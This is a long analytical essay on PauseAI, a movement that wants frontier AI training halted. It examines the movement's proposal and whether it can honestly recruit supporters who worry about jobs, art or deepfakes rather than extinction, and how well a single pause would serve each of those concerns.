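# PauseAI's appeal to many motives for halting frontier AI

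## What PauseAI is and what it asks for

PauseAI is an international protest and lobbying movement that wants governments to halt the development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and their successors. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, started it in Utrecht in May 2023. Most of its leaders fear that advanced AI could kill all or nearly all humans. This danger is called extinction risk, though many writers use "existential risk" or "x-risk", which also cover other permanent catastrophes. PauseAI would also like support from the many people who dislike AI for other reasons, such as lost work, art copied without consent, deepfakes, or a data centre being built nearby.

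Can a movement led mostly by people who fear extinction honestly and usefully recruit people who want a pause for other reasons? Honesty depends on whether the recruits know what they are backing, and usefulness on whether they turn up and whether the pause would help with what worries them. Judging either starts with what PauseAI asks for and how it explains itself.

### From the open letter to a movement

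PauseAI's name came from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The letter appeared a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, and it asked all AI labs to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It warned of AI-written propaganda, the automation of jobs, human obsolescence and a loss of control over society. More than 30,000 people signed it.

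The letter's mix of concerns drew criticism. Timnit Gebru, a researcher on the present-day harms of AI, and others complained that it emphasized a science-fiction scenario at the expense of current problems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that AI could exterminate humanity, thought the letter asked for far too little. The Future of Life Institute responded to the first complaint in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*. Asked whether it was unconcerned about present harms, the institute answered "Absolutely not" and named discrimination, bias and misinformation.

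Meindertsma's own motive was narrower than the many reasons given in the letter that inspired PauseAI. He had worried about AI since reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), and PauseAI's *About Us* page says he put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks. He also made the case in an article with Otto Barten, who directs the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such dangers. Their article opened with extinction and the scientists who had warned of it. The Dutch foundation behind the movement has a similarly narrow stated purpose, which PauseAI's *Legal information* page gives as "Mitigate the most catastrophic risks of AI." PauseAI remains linked to the letter through the Future of Life Institute, which is now its largest single funder, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026).

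### The text of the demand

PauseAI sets out its demand on a web page called the PauseAI Proposal, which it has revised several times. In the version of 9 October 2024, PauseAI (2024) asked governments to "Implement a pause on the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" until people know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control. A system falls under the ban if it meets any one of three tests:

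- it has more than 10^12 parameters (a trillion of the adjustable numbers inside a model);
- its training takes more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic unit of computing work;
- its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

Narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer, stay legal. PauseAI's *FAQ* adds that almost all existing AI would stay legal as well.

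By 4 February 2025, PauseAI had dropped the reference to GPT-4. It now asked for a "temporary pause" on "the most powerful general AI systems", and its third test became an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects (PauseAI, 2025). This left the threshold about where it was, because GPT-4 itself scored about 86%. Many models have since passed that score, including some fairly small ones, so the proposal, if read literally, would now stop the training of much more than frontier models. This weakens the FAQ's reassurance.

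PauseAI does not expect any company or country to stop by itself for long. It urges individual governments, above all the United States, to act at once, but its *Theory of Change* page rests the plan on an international treaty and cites the bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The treaty would create an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate. The agency would approve each new training run above a certain size, approve each release after testing for dangerous capabilities, and hold regular meetings on the state of safety research. The proposal's example threshold for training runs is one billion parameters, a thousandth of the limit in the ban, so the agency would license far more models than it would forbid. To catch cheats, governments would track AI chips, inspect data centres and chip factories,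 monitor energy use and reward whistleblowers. PauseAI thinks this is feasible because so few firms make the chips.

PauseAI's plan for getting such a treaty has changed more than the treaty's proposed contents. In October 2024 it hoped that every UN member state would sign one at a summit. Four months later it conceded that three AI safety summits had produced nothing binding, and it called for a faster process that included the United States and China and that no single country could veto. In extracts from the April 2026 version, PauseAI (2026) would also let a large enough coalition of countries veto the release of even a *safe* superhuman system, and object to the instructions or values that its makers give it. This makes "democratic control" somewhat more specific, although governments would hold that control and voters would have it only indirectly.

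It is less clear when the pause would end. The proposal allows that the alignment problem, the task of making AI systems reliably act in line with human values, may never have a solution, in which case the training would never resume. PauseAI's *Core Positions*, a list of ten claims that every chapter must adopt, predicts that alignment "will very likely not be solved within the next decade." PauseAI is therefore asking for a halt that it expects to last more than ten years and that could be permanent.

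"Temporary" is an odd word for that, and PauseAI removed it from the one-sentence statement that supporters sign, after more than 700 people had signed. Its newsletter explained that some readers had reasonably taken the word as a promise of a short wait. In March 2026, the website's list of pages still summed up the proposal as a "temporary pause". The same month, in its Federation Charter, PauseAI (2026) described a pause with a different end condition, lasting "until binding international safety standards are in place", so that legislation has time to catch up. Governments could conceivably write such standards in a few years, but nobody knows whether anyone can solve alignment, so someone who signs up for a pause until standards are in place might be quite surprised to get one that lasts until alignment is solved.

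The proposal also lists two measures that would "effectively slow down" AI. One would make developers liable for crimes that people commit with their systems. The other would ban training on copyrighted material, which PauseAI says "helps with copyright issues, slows growing inequality and slows down progress towards superintelligence." The ban is the part of the proposal that addresses an illustrator's concerns, but even here PauseAI's justification is partly that it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. The ban has also become less prominent. An older summary, on a preview copy of the website where PauseAI still used the GPT-4 limit, named the copyright ban and developer liability in the same sentence as the pause, while the 2026 summary mentions only the pause.

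### Who speaks for PauseAI

PauseAI describes itself as a federation of local chapters coordinated by a central body, PauseAI Global. Maxime Fournes, a former machine learning engineer, became chief executive of PauseAI Global in December 2025. He previously directed PauseAI France, and PauseAI's *Meet our new CEO, Maxime Fournes* credits him with the chapter's rapid growth and with dozens of French press articles about its protests. Meindertsma now chairs the board, and Barten sits on it. The movement has national organisers in countries including Canada, Kenya, Serbia and Australia. Joseph Miller, an AI safety researcher, leads PauseAI UK, which costs about £100,000 a year to run, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*.

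Chapters plan most of their own work, but the Charter commits them to "a common message", so the central documents are a fair guide to what the movement stands for.

They are a poor guide to PauseAI US, a separate organisation under Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology and worked on animal welfare before AI. The shared name has confused volunteers and funders, and in September 2026 PauseAI Global publicly broke with her. *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes an email from PauseAI's chief executive that "officially disendorses current PauseAI US leadership". The stated reason was Elmore's attacks on the character of people in and around AI companies. The quarrel was about how to treat opponents, and the email's stated principle doesn't address whether supporters should fear extinction or unemployment.

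### The protests of 2023 to 2025

PauseAI held what it regards as its first public action on 23 May 2023, outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. Politico counted five protesters, who demanded an international summit on pausing AI. Over the following months PauseAI called more protests, including one in London's Parliament Square and one in Melbourne, where OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving a talk. When the British government held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, PauseAI protested outside, asking governments to do more. Meindertsma considered the declaration that governments signed there a small first step and wanted binding treaties.

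PauseAI protested at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 12 February 2024, partly because OpenAI had changed a usage policy that prohibited military uses of its models. PauseAI shared the event with "No AGI", an informal campaign against artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of task. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* traces a more radical group, Stop AI, to that campaign. PauseAI says Stop AI's founders split off because PauseAI would not let them take illegal direct action.

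On 13 May 2024, shortly before the next summit in Seoul, supporters protested in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany and Norway. In San Francisco their placards read "When in doubt, pause" and "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience". Neither slogan mentions a danger, so people with almost any grievance against the company could have carried them. PauseAI called another international protest in November 2024. Groups in Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo joined a larger one timed for the Paris summit in February 2025.

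In June 2025 PauseAI held what it called its biggest protest yet, outside Google DeepMind's London office. It accused the company of breaking safety commitments made at the Seoul summit. Parliamentarians from across the UK supported the complaint in an open letter to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis.

PauseAI's list of milestones gives the number of countries in its "biggest" protest, but not the number of people. Transformer still described the movement's protests as small in November 2025. *One year of PauseAI UK* reports that attendance in Britain has doubled about every seven months from a low base. The much larger marches came only in 2026. Some protests were about military use or broken corporate promises, which could also concern someone indifferent to extinction, but no protest on the milestone list had jobs or art as its theme.

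### How PauseAI presents the risks

An early PauseAI leaflet, from about late 2023, focuses solely on the danger of losing control of AI and does not mention jobs, art or misinformation. In it, PauseAI quotes scientists on that danger, warns that "No one has a serious plan to safeguard humanity" and answers objections, such as the claim that an AI without a body could not hurt anyone. It responds to that claim with examples including engineered viruses, hacked pipelines and autonomous drones.

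The website covers a wider range of risks, at least on the surface. Its risks page includes the line "AI threatens our democracy, our technology, and our species", with the species last. The FAQ introduces PauseAI as a community working to reduce the risks of AI "(including the risk of human extinction)", which puts the founder's main reason for starting the movement in brackets. Extinction gets more attention further into the site. Several of the FAQ's seventeen questions are about it: how likely it is, whether GPT-4 will kill us, and whether AI companies promote the idea to manipulate people. None is about jobs, art or misinformation. As of March 2026, the site's list of pages included seven, apart from the general risks page, whose titles or summaries concerned extinction, existential risk or an AI takeover. One page dealt with the environment, and no title mentioned employment, artists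 or misinformation.

Visitors to the website can therefore find the movement's priorities in two clicks, but someone who reads only the slogan could get a different idea of them.

The Core Positions, which derive from a September 2025 text, make the ranking explicit. Catastrophe from uncontrolled AGI is the fifth of the ten claims. The eighth covers disinformation, bias and job displacement. In it, PauseAI accepts that these harms are "genuine", adds that the speed of AI progress makes them worse, and calls it "a fundamental error" to address only today's harms. Art is not on the list. This is a fairly candid statement of PauseAI's belief that present-day harms matter, partly as symptoms of a race whose worst outcome is still to come.

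PauseAI's *Core Messaging and Talking Points* advises spokespeople, "Don't lead with science fiction", and tells them to start with what listeners already see, such as AI writing emails, generating images and replacing customer service jobs. The next line in the script is "And this is just the beginning", and the talk then moves on to superintelligence and the lack of any known way to make it safe. This is entry-point messaging, which starts from a familiar concern to lead people to extinction risk. The script mentions customer service jobs to show how powerful AI has become and doesn't propose any help for people who lose them.

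## Views inside PauseAI on which motives to appeal to

The script gives spokespeople a starting point, but PauseAI's organisers have not agreed on how to approach people who want AI stopped but don't think much about extinction. Some would accept these supporters without trying to change their views, some hope to persuade them about extinction later, and others want extinction on the placards from the start. Several organisers lean towards more than one of these approaches, occasionally in the same document.

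### The open coalition

Elmore makes the fullest case for accepting supporters whatever their motives. In a fundraising question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, she said that PauseAI US is open to anyone who supports a halt, "for whatever reason they may have". The members she listed include artists who object to lost work and abuse of copyright, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA who want to protect their digital identities, diplomats worried about inequality between the Global North and South, climate activists, campaigners against deepfakes, and people who fear that AI will take away all meaningful human agency. Elmore mainly fears extinction, but she also worries that AI systems might become sentient, and thinks a pause is the only safe step for their sake too.

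Elmore argues that nobody can predict everything a much more powerful AI system might do, so nobody can list every possible harm and write a rule against each one. Not building the system avoids all the harms it would have caused, including those nobody thought of, so people can back a pause together without agreeing on which danger is worst. She concludes that the feud between people who study present-day harms and people who fear extinction makes little sense, because both would benefit from a pause. She made the same case to Wired in May 2024, in remarks that Slashdot's *How Do You Protest AI Development?* reprinted: "Pause is the only solution that addresses all of them." This claim is more plausible for harms that future models would cause than for those that existing models already cause.

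In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Felix De Simone, an organising director at PauseAI US, said the group welcomes people with all sorts of concerns, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. That condition could exclude more people than it seems to. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes a musician at a London march in February 2026 who wanted a licensing scheme for legitimate uses of AI instead of an outright ban. Someone like that might march with PauseAI but want something quite different from what it is asking for.

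Elmore is much stricter about where people work than about what they fear. A commenter under *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US* quotes her as writing, "It's wrong to work for the AI companies and it's wrong to defend them." So her coalition has room for an actor who has never thought about extinction, but not for a safety researcher at Anthropic who fears it as much as she does. This is consistent, since opposition to building the next system unites her coalition, but it means "whatever reason" describes her policy on motives and not on employers.

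Critics of broad coalitions mostly worry about what the new allies would do to the message. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved into AI safety, told Transformer that "passionate people" with a poor grasp of the situation would overwhelm an alliance with wider anti-AI groups, and that the two sides have trouble agreeing on data centres' water use, for example. A participant in a 2024 protest outside OpenAI recalled that the most talented speaker by far was a woman who condemned AI companies' part in violence against Palestinians. A critic in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* applied the same reasoning to PauseAI itself, treating it as "dead weight" on a team of policy professionals who must guard against its mistakes. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, is more hopeful about broad coalitions. She told Transformer that the climate movement's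 mix of groups works because they all want to slow and reverse warming, though she wondered whether people worried about AI could ever settle on one aim. Elmore would presumably answer that they already share the aim of a pause.

Another objection is to the artists' cause itself. *Slightly against aligning with neo-luddites*, a forum post written during artists' protests against AI images in December 2022, expresses sympathy for those who would lose income but argues that nearly free, personalised entertainment would be enormously valuable. Anyone in PauseAI who agrees with that would have an awkward disagreement with illustrators that is unrelated to extinction.

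### Starting with jobs and art

An organiser at PauseAI Global once thought that people who supported a pause for any reason would eventually come to fear extinction too, just as people who become vegan for the environment usually come to accept the moral case against eating animals. The organiser also thought it would be more efficient to start with familiar worries, because more people will listen to them than to a warning that everyone might die.

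The analogy partly holds. A person who has already given up meat for the climate can accept the moral argument without changing their diet further, just as a supporter of the pause who comes to fear extinction doesn't have to support anything new. But the vegan has to care more about the killing of animals, which certainly happens, whereas the illustrator has to believe a forecast about machines that nobody has built. Years of campaigning about copyright might not make that forecast any more plausible.

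Another argument for beginning with familiar concerns is that people need to feel they can do something. A biomedicine graduate who had followed the debate since 2023 wrote on LessWrong that most people who hear about AI risk soon give up because they see no way to influence it. If they are told that software might take the planet apart atom by atom, the graduate wrote, they will "blankly stare at you with bewilderment". The graduate suggested beginning with jobs, deepfakes and the concentration of power, and celebrating small victories, so that people would have some momentum when the conversation reached extinction. This argument is better than the vegan one because it explains why the order might matter, though it depends on there being some victories to celebrate.

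Miller holds a gentler version of this view. In *One year of PauseAI UK* he calls job automation and autonomous killer robots "very important concerns in their own right" and a "good stepping stone" towards confronting extinction. PauseAI UK presents the risks as a single spectrum that the world moves along as AI becomes more powerful. If this is right, a speech about jobs is already about the early part of the same problem, and the speaker doesn't need to change the subject later. In 2024, after talking to artists who had lost work to image generators, Miller told Wired that their problems were real and were "signs of much more dangerous things to come".

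The spectrum suits some concerns better than others. Mass unemployment and loss of control could both result from AI that can do whatever people can do, so someone who takes one seriously has a reason to consider the other. But the objection to copying art without consent is about what companies may use as training data, and it would be just as strong if AI never improved again.

### Extinction first

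In a 2025 LessWrong comment, the organiser who had believed in the vegan analogy described giving it up after about a year of soul-searching. "Everything we do should have the threat of extinction front-and-centre," the organiser wrote. One reason was that recruiting people over other concerns had proved harder than expected. The other was that success "would have been pointed in the wrong direction". A movement full of people who joined over copyright, for example, would probably spend its time on that issue. This second reason matters more, because better recruiting would not remove it.

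The rule restricts the reason PauseAI gives for a protest but still leaves it fairly free to choose the occasion. The organiser's example was the June 2025 protest over Google DeepMind's broken safety commitments, where protesters used signs, speeches and a comic sketch to present extinction as a major reason to care. The organiser accepted that humanity's survival probably did not depend on those commitments, and called the protest a compromise between the real reason for concern and an issue on which the company was clearly in the wrong.

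The comment appeared under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, a post by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. Soares urges people to state their actual beliefs about AI "loudly and often". He recalls a dinner with an elected official where the boldest concern the other guests raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that they were more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, possibly starting within three years.

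Soares also describes seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the blunt book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Of about seven national security professionals they approached, five praised it strongly and one gave a qualified statement. Most of the elected officials and AI workers they approached declined to comment. The praise is encouraging for a book with such a title, but it came from a handful of specialists and gives little idea of how an illustrator or a call centre worker would react to a leaflet.

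His other example is SB 1047, a California bill that, in his summary, more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction. The governor vetoed the bill, and a friend who had helped write it concluded that it was slightly too controversial. Soares drew the opposite lesson. He thought politicians had treated AI regulation as a fight over an ordinary industry, and that a bill requiring paperwork to avert the end of the world was bound to look suspicious: "People can often tell when you're being fishy." He admits that the veto is consistent with both views.

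A numbered summary of the post, in the comments on the LessWrong copy, *A case for courage when speaking of AI danger*, adds several drawbacks of voicing a milder concern in place of one's real one. Doing so uses up time, confuses people who are trying to understand the situation, and can make enemies of people who agree about the great danger but dislike the smaller complaint. For PauseAI, that group would include people who fear superintelligence but enjoy AI art.

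One commenter in the thread objected that a stricter bill would obviously have had less chance of passing. Soares recalled having thought so too when he gave the advice, although he expected it to improve the public conversation. Another commenter, arguing from the view that the danger is nearer 25% than 90%, said they could not honestly announce that AI development "should stop" without knowing what kind of stop the coalition wanted. They compared this to Iranian leftists who confidently demanded an end to the Shah's regime and then got an outcome they had not expected. People who fear extinction can therefore speak plainly and still disagree about what to call for. In the later discussion of PauseAI's break with Elmore, a commenter warned that making fear of extinction the dividing line could drive away powerful allies who worry about surveillance, mass job loss or concentrated power.

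Soares criticises people who believe one thing and talk about another, such as an organiser who fears extinction but talks about copyright. His argument has less force against an open coalition, where an illustrator who complains about copyright and a campaigner who fears extinction can each say what they think.

### Joint marches and a revocable brand

Miller has tried something like that in practice. PauseAI UK organised the London march of February 2026 with Pull the Plug, a new group focused on present-day harms. Beforehand, Miller said that most people in AI safety like the idea of broad protests until they have to work with groups that don't emphasise extinction. He was excited about the partnership, but he kept the two brands distinct by giving PauseAI UK its own sign-up page and its own demands, all about slowing frontier development. People who came because of chatbots in schools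 could march without joining an organisation whose main fear they did not share. PauseAI UK lost some chances to recruit them, but fewer people on its mailing list should be surprised by the emails they get.

Miller's reasons for focusing on future AI are partly strategic. He argues in *One year of PauseAI UK* that a group known for warning about superhuman AI will grow automatically as AI improves, and can grow faster than groups devoted to existing harms. Watering down a demand often brings short-term rewards, but he thinks the name PauseAI guards against this because an organisation with that name would be embarrassed to settle for labels on AI images. The chapter chose a similarly explicit name, March Against AI Extinction, for its next big march in November 2026.

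PauseAI Global's strategy is to seek broad support for a narrow message. In mid-2026, Fournes and Matilda da Rui, the deputy director of PauseAI UK, argued in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* that reaching critical mass within two or three years "requires a broad church". By that they mean the mainstream political spectrum, which they want to unite around the idea that a handful of AI labs, caught in a race, threaten humanity's self-determination and freedom. A conservative and a socialist could both accept that idea without first having an opinion about extinction.

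They are much warier of people who simply dislike AI. One way they think the movement could fail is "Luddite-coding", in which the public comes to see PauseAI as opposed to technology in general, and they count supporters who describe themselves in anti-tech terms as a warning sign. Their remedy is "explicit non-association with general anti-AI sentiment". They also refuse to ally with anyone they expect to foster violence, which they associate with parts of the anti-AI scene. This is hard to reconcile with Elmore's list, because some of her artists and climate activists presumably dislike AI in general and would be welcome under her policy for that reason.

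To keep the movement on course, da Rui and Fournes rely on rules for chapters. Chapters may add to the movement's shared documents, such as the code of conduct, but may not contradict them. They pass important press requests to the communications director. If a chapter strays, PauseAI Global can revoke its licence to use the name, and was working towards control of the web domains and social media channels that chapters depend on. On paper, these powers could stop a national chapter from turning into a copyright campaign, but they have little influence over why its members joined.

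A founding director of PauseAI Australia, replying to the strategy, estimated that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. In response, the chapter keeps its core message to politicians and journalists on extinction, and steers conversations about data centres back to it. Welcoming people with other motives while putting extinction first in messaging is probably the most natural compromise for an organisation in PauseAI's position, but it creates a different honesty problem. Da Rui and Fournes want to show politicians a constituency of voters who care about catastrophic risk, one that they "can see and count". If the Australian estimate is roughly right and holds elsewhere, a politician who counts every supporter as a voter worried about extinction will get about twice the true number.

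In the strategy, Da Rui and Fournes call the pause "an instrument, not our end goal", and would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. That alternative might not help supporters who joined for other reasons, such as protecting their jobs.

### The charge of opportunism

Andrew Ng, a prominent machine learning researcher and teacher, thinks much campaigning against AI is opportunistic. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng (2026) objects to organisations that survey the public to find messages that will turn people against AI, and cites a large message test by a British group. He does not name PauseAI. His targets include lobbyists, politicians, AI companies that want regulations to hold back their competitors, and individuals looking for attention or profit. He says he deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects their intellectual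 honesty, and he judges campaigners partly by whether their position is consistent or changes with whatever will sway the public at the moment. Ng is not neutral either, since the same letter supports a federal law to override state limits on AI development.

Extinction-first organisers do fairly well by Ng's test, and he and Soares unexpectedly agree on what makes a campaigner trustworthy. The open coalition also passes if each member argues from a real concern. Entry-point messaging is more open to Ng's criticism, because organisers who use it choose their opening argument according to what listeners will respond to. PauseAI can fairly reply that it has wanted a halt to frontier AI since 2023 and publishes its main reason for wanting one. The groups Ng describes, by contrast, would change their reason whenever the polling changed.

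In 2024, a commenter from inside the AI safety community raised a related worry under Miller's essay on why he works for PauseAI. The commenter feared that a mass movement would give up careful, truthful thinking for influence, "sacrificing our epistemics" (the standards by which people form their beliefs) for "+30% social clout". Miller thought this was probably the best argument against PauseAI, but he answered that its leaders could stay largely honest and still have broad appeal. He wrote that most people don't mind if a leader says "I in particular care mostly about x-risk" and then proposes a coalition with artists who have lost work to AI.

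That seems right, and Elmore's answer on the forum did almost exactly this. But Miller also said that emotional appeals are the only way to persuade large numbers of people, and that an "emotional, epistemically questionable mass movement" for pandemic preparedness would probably have been very helpful before Covid. So he defends honesty about motives but is fairly tolerant of weak arguments, and the commenter was worried about both.

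The dispute is easier to judge if one distinguishes between allying with people, choosing what to stress and hiding one's main reason. Allies don't have to misrepresent their views. PauseAI and an artists' group can march together for different reasons, and they owe the marchers only a clear account of who is asking for what, which Miller's separate demands provide.

Choosing what to stress is normal in politics, and whether it misleads depends on what the speaker believes. An organiser who thinks unemployment is a serious harm can honestly open with it when speaking to a trade union, even if extinction worries them more. But an organiser is using the audience if they privately consider unemployment a distraction and mention it only because it works. Outsiders can't always tell which is happening, since the speech could be the same. It helps if the speaker gives their main reason before asking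 for a signature.

None of PauseAI's organisers argues for hiding the fear of extinction. A supporter who attended the February 2026 march, and who favoured the joint protest, came closest to complaining that it was hidden, commenting under da Rui and Fournes's post that a PauseAI representative had given a speech without mentioning extinction. PauseAI's press release for the march was open about the fear, quoting the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who compared the race to superintelligence to "playing Russian roulette with everyone on the planet" (PauseAI, 2026). Because the event's publicity mentioned extinction, its absence from one speech is a matter of emphasis. The supporter had also noticed the omission in British campaigns to contact MPs, which is more troubling because an MP who receives a letter about AI is unlikely to look up the sender's press releases, and may never learn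 the main reason for the letter if the letter leaves it out.

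## Whether one pause would serve all these motives

Elmore's claim that a pause addresses every danger at once combines two separate ideas. The first is that people who doubt that AI will kill everyone can still have good reason to want a pause. The second is that people with different reasons want the same pause, covering the same systems and ending at the same time. If only the first is true, PauseAI could recruit a wide range of supporters who disagree about almost every detail of the treaty.

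### Agreeing on an act without agreeing why

*Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), by the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes how people in legal disputes agree on a result, and on fairly narrow explanations for it, without settling any fundamental principle. For example, someone who judges laws by their consequences and someone who judges them by moral duties can both support a speed limit. Sunstein observed that when people disagree about an abstraction, they move to something more particular. Two people who like the slogan "Pause AI" don't yet have an agreement of this kind, but they might if they accepted the same limit on training runs.

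Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas brought the idea to AI policy. *Bridging the Gap* (2021) proposed that researchers worried about near-term harms and researchers worried about distant catastrophes should cooperate on urgent practical problems when they are unlikely to settle their differences soon. One of its precedents was the group of scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s, kept to concrete policy goals, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. For AI, Stix and Maas suggested working together on norms for publishing risky research, rules for military AI, measures against disinformation, and protection from political manipulation. They did not include a halt to training among their examples, though they were writing almost two years before ChatGPT came out.

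They warned that an agreement like this can be brittle, because people who skip the argument about reasons may not find out where their agreement stops. It is also a stopgap, and reaching it too early can cut short a debate that would have led both sides to prefer a different policy. In their view, the worst outcome is agreement on a vague principle, such as responsible AI development, which hides the disagreement and produces no policy. PauseAI's proposal mostly avoids vagueness because it has numerical thresholds and an agency to apply them, so brittleness is the bigger worry.

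### Which systems to halt

Matrice Jacobine, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubted that one restriction could help everyone. Jacobine argued in *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* that halting language models above a certain size "will do ~nothing for non-x-risk AI worries", while restricting smaller systems such as art generators would do almost nothing about extinction and probably make matters worse. The biggest AI companies can already negotiate deals with the biggest copyright owners, but independent research groups such as EleutherAI depend on open datasets. A copyright rule could therefore hurt the independent groups and entrench the companies PauseAI most wants to stop.

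Greg Colbourn, a supporter of a pause, replied that the coalition's focus is on pausing AI, "which will help all anti-AI causes." Neither he nor the person he was answering is quite right. Someone who fears losing their job in five years is mostly worried about models that nobody has trained yet, and a halt to training could clearly help with that. But a halt would do nothing about a model that has already been trained on an illustrator's work and is on sale.

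Jacobine's point about entrenchment is harder to dismiss, although it depends on the wording of the rule. PauseAI's proposed ban on training with copyrighted material has no exception for licensed work. Read literally, it would prevent large companies from avoiding the ban by buying licences, but it would also deprive artists of the licence fees that some of them want. The pause could entrench companies too. It would restrict the largest developers first, but they would keep selling the best existing models, and no competitor could legally train a better one.

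Da Rui and Fournes ask for one thing anyway because, they write, a movement can't rally behind "a carefully hedged portfolio of policy options". That is probably true, and it explains why PauseAI needs a single demand, but it doesn't show that the demand would suit everyone who might join.

### Five people and one demand

The table shows roughly what five possible supporters would get if governments adopted PauseAI's demand as written and it worked. The demand includes a copyright ban and exempts narrow systems and almost all existing ones.

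| Supporter | What the pause would change | What it would leave | When they might agree to end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator | No new training on copyrighted art | Image generators already on sale | When artists can refuse or get paid |
| Call-centre worker | No much more capable successors to handle the harder calls | Today's chatbots, as more companies adopt them | When they have a secure income or other work |
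| Voter worried about deepfakes | Possibly slower progress in automated persuasion | Current voice and video tools, including copies people have downloaded | When fakes are easy to trace |
| Data-centre neighbour | Less demand for new training sites | The site next door, and sites that run existing models | When the local dispute is over |
| Person who fears extinction | No legal training of the systems they fear most | Secret training, and algorithms that need less computing power | When new systems are demonstrably safe, which may be never |

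Without the copyright ban, a company could keep training image generators if they counted as narrow systems, so the pause would do very little for the illustrator.

A pause would probably help the voter least, because convincing fakes don't need a frontier model. PauseAI's proposed agency would test for a list of dangerous capabilities. Under the proposal, that list may change, so governments could add impersonation to it. That would help with new tools, but the rule would apply to releases and wouldn't require a halt to frontier training.

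Someone who objects to a nearby data centre might expect more from a pause than it would deliver. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying such agreements, models a pause in which everyone complies but the supply of computing power keeps growing, so the new chips would still need data centres to house them. PauseAI suggests that governments consider limiting advances in chip design in the long term, but this would limit the power of each chip, not the number of buildings a company fills with them. Opposing the planning application would be a much more direct remedy.

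The pause is designed only for people who fear extinction, and even for them it has a gap. Finke points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) that a cap on computing power does not stop progress, because developers can still improve their data and algorithms. PauseAI's separate test for expected capability is meant to cover this, but it is harder to verify than a chip count. PauseAI also suggests considering limits on publishing more efficient training methods.

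### Work during a pause

The call-centre worker is the hardest of the five to advise, because both existing and future models could affect the job. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, the workforce data company Revelio Labs reported that worldwide call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, after 62 quarters without an annual fall.

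The decline may not affect every country in the same way. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that offshore call centres were still growing. The economist Emma Harrington suggested to the magazine that AI makes it easier to trade labour between countries by reducing language barriers. If so, the same tool might eliminate a job in Ohio and create one in Manila, and the two workers would have opposite interests in a pause.

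Broader American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP, whose records cover millions of workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), found no economy-wide job loss from AI. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Between November 2022 and June 2026, young workers' employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Separate charts of customer service representatives from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, also show employment of older workers holding roughly steady or growing.

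The gap arose mainly because employers hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs. Irwin and Brown, in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), likewise suggest that AI's effects may be appearing as slower hiring rather than rising unemployment. The typical victim may therefore be someone who never got the job and may not know that AI was involved.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they are describing a pattern and have not measured what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it opened before generative AI was in wide use, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But the gap remains when they exclude technology firms or control for rising interest rates, and the declines are concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. AI probably explains part of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

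For PauseAI, it also matters whether new or existing models are responsible for the gap, which grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later. In that time developers released better models, but employers also found more uses for the ones they already had, and the payroll data don't show how much each contributed. A pause in July 2025 might have prevented much of the increase if better models drove it, but the gap would have kept widening anyway if adoption did. Companies usually take years to reorganise work around a new technology, so a pause would probably slow the effect on jobs without stopping it. Finke also expects that companies could keep deploying systems at least as powerful as today's under an international limit.

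### What a pause would cost

A pause has drawbacks for these people too. In the same forum thread as Jacobine, Matthew Barnett argued that hastening technology is usually good, because a cure for cancer that arrives in five years instead of fifteen saves everyone who would have died in between. He expects AI to speed up medicine and economic growth, so he considers delay harmful. He would reject a five-year delay that cut existential risk by 0.001 percentage points, but would seriously consider supporting PauseAI if the delay cut it by about ten points, though he finds a reduction that large implausible.

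Jacobine, despite disliking PauseAI's strategy, objected that this depends on how much one values people who don't exist yet. If everyone who could live in the future counts, even a tiny reduction in extinction risk might outweigh a long delay. Barnett answered that the future is too uncertain to give up large, clear benefits for a slight, speculative gain.

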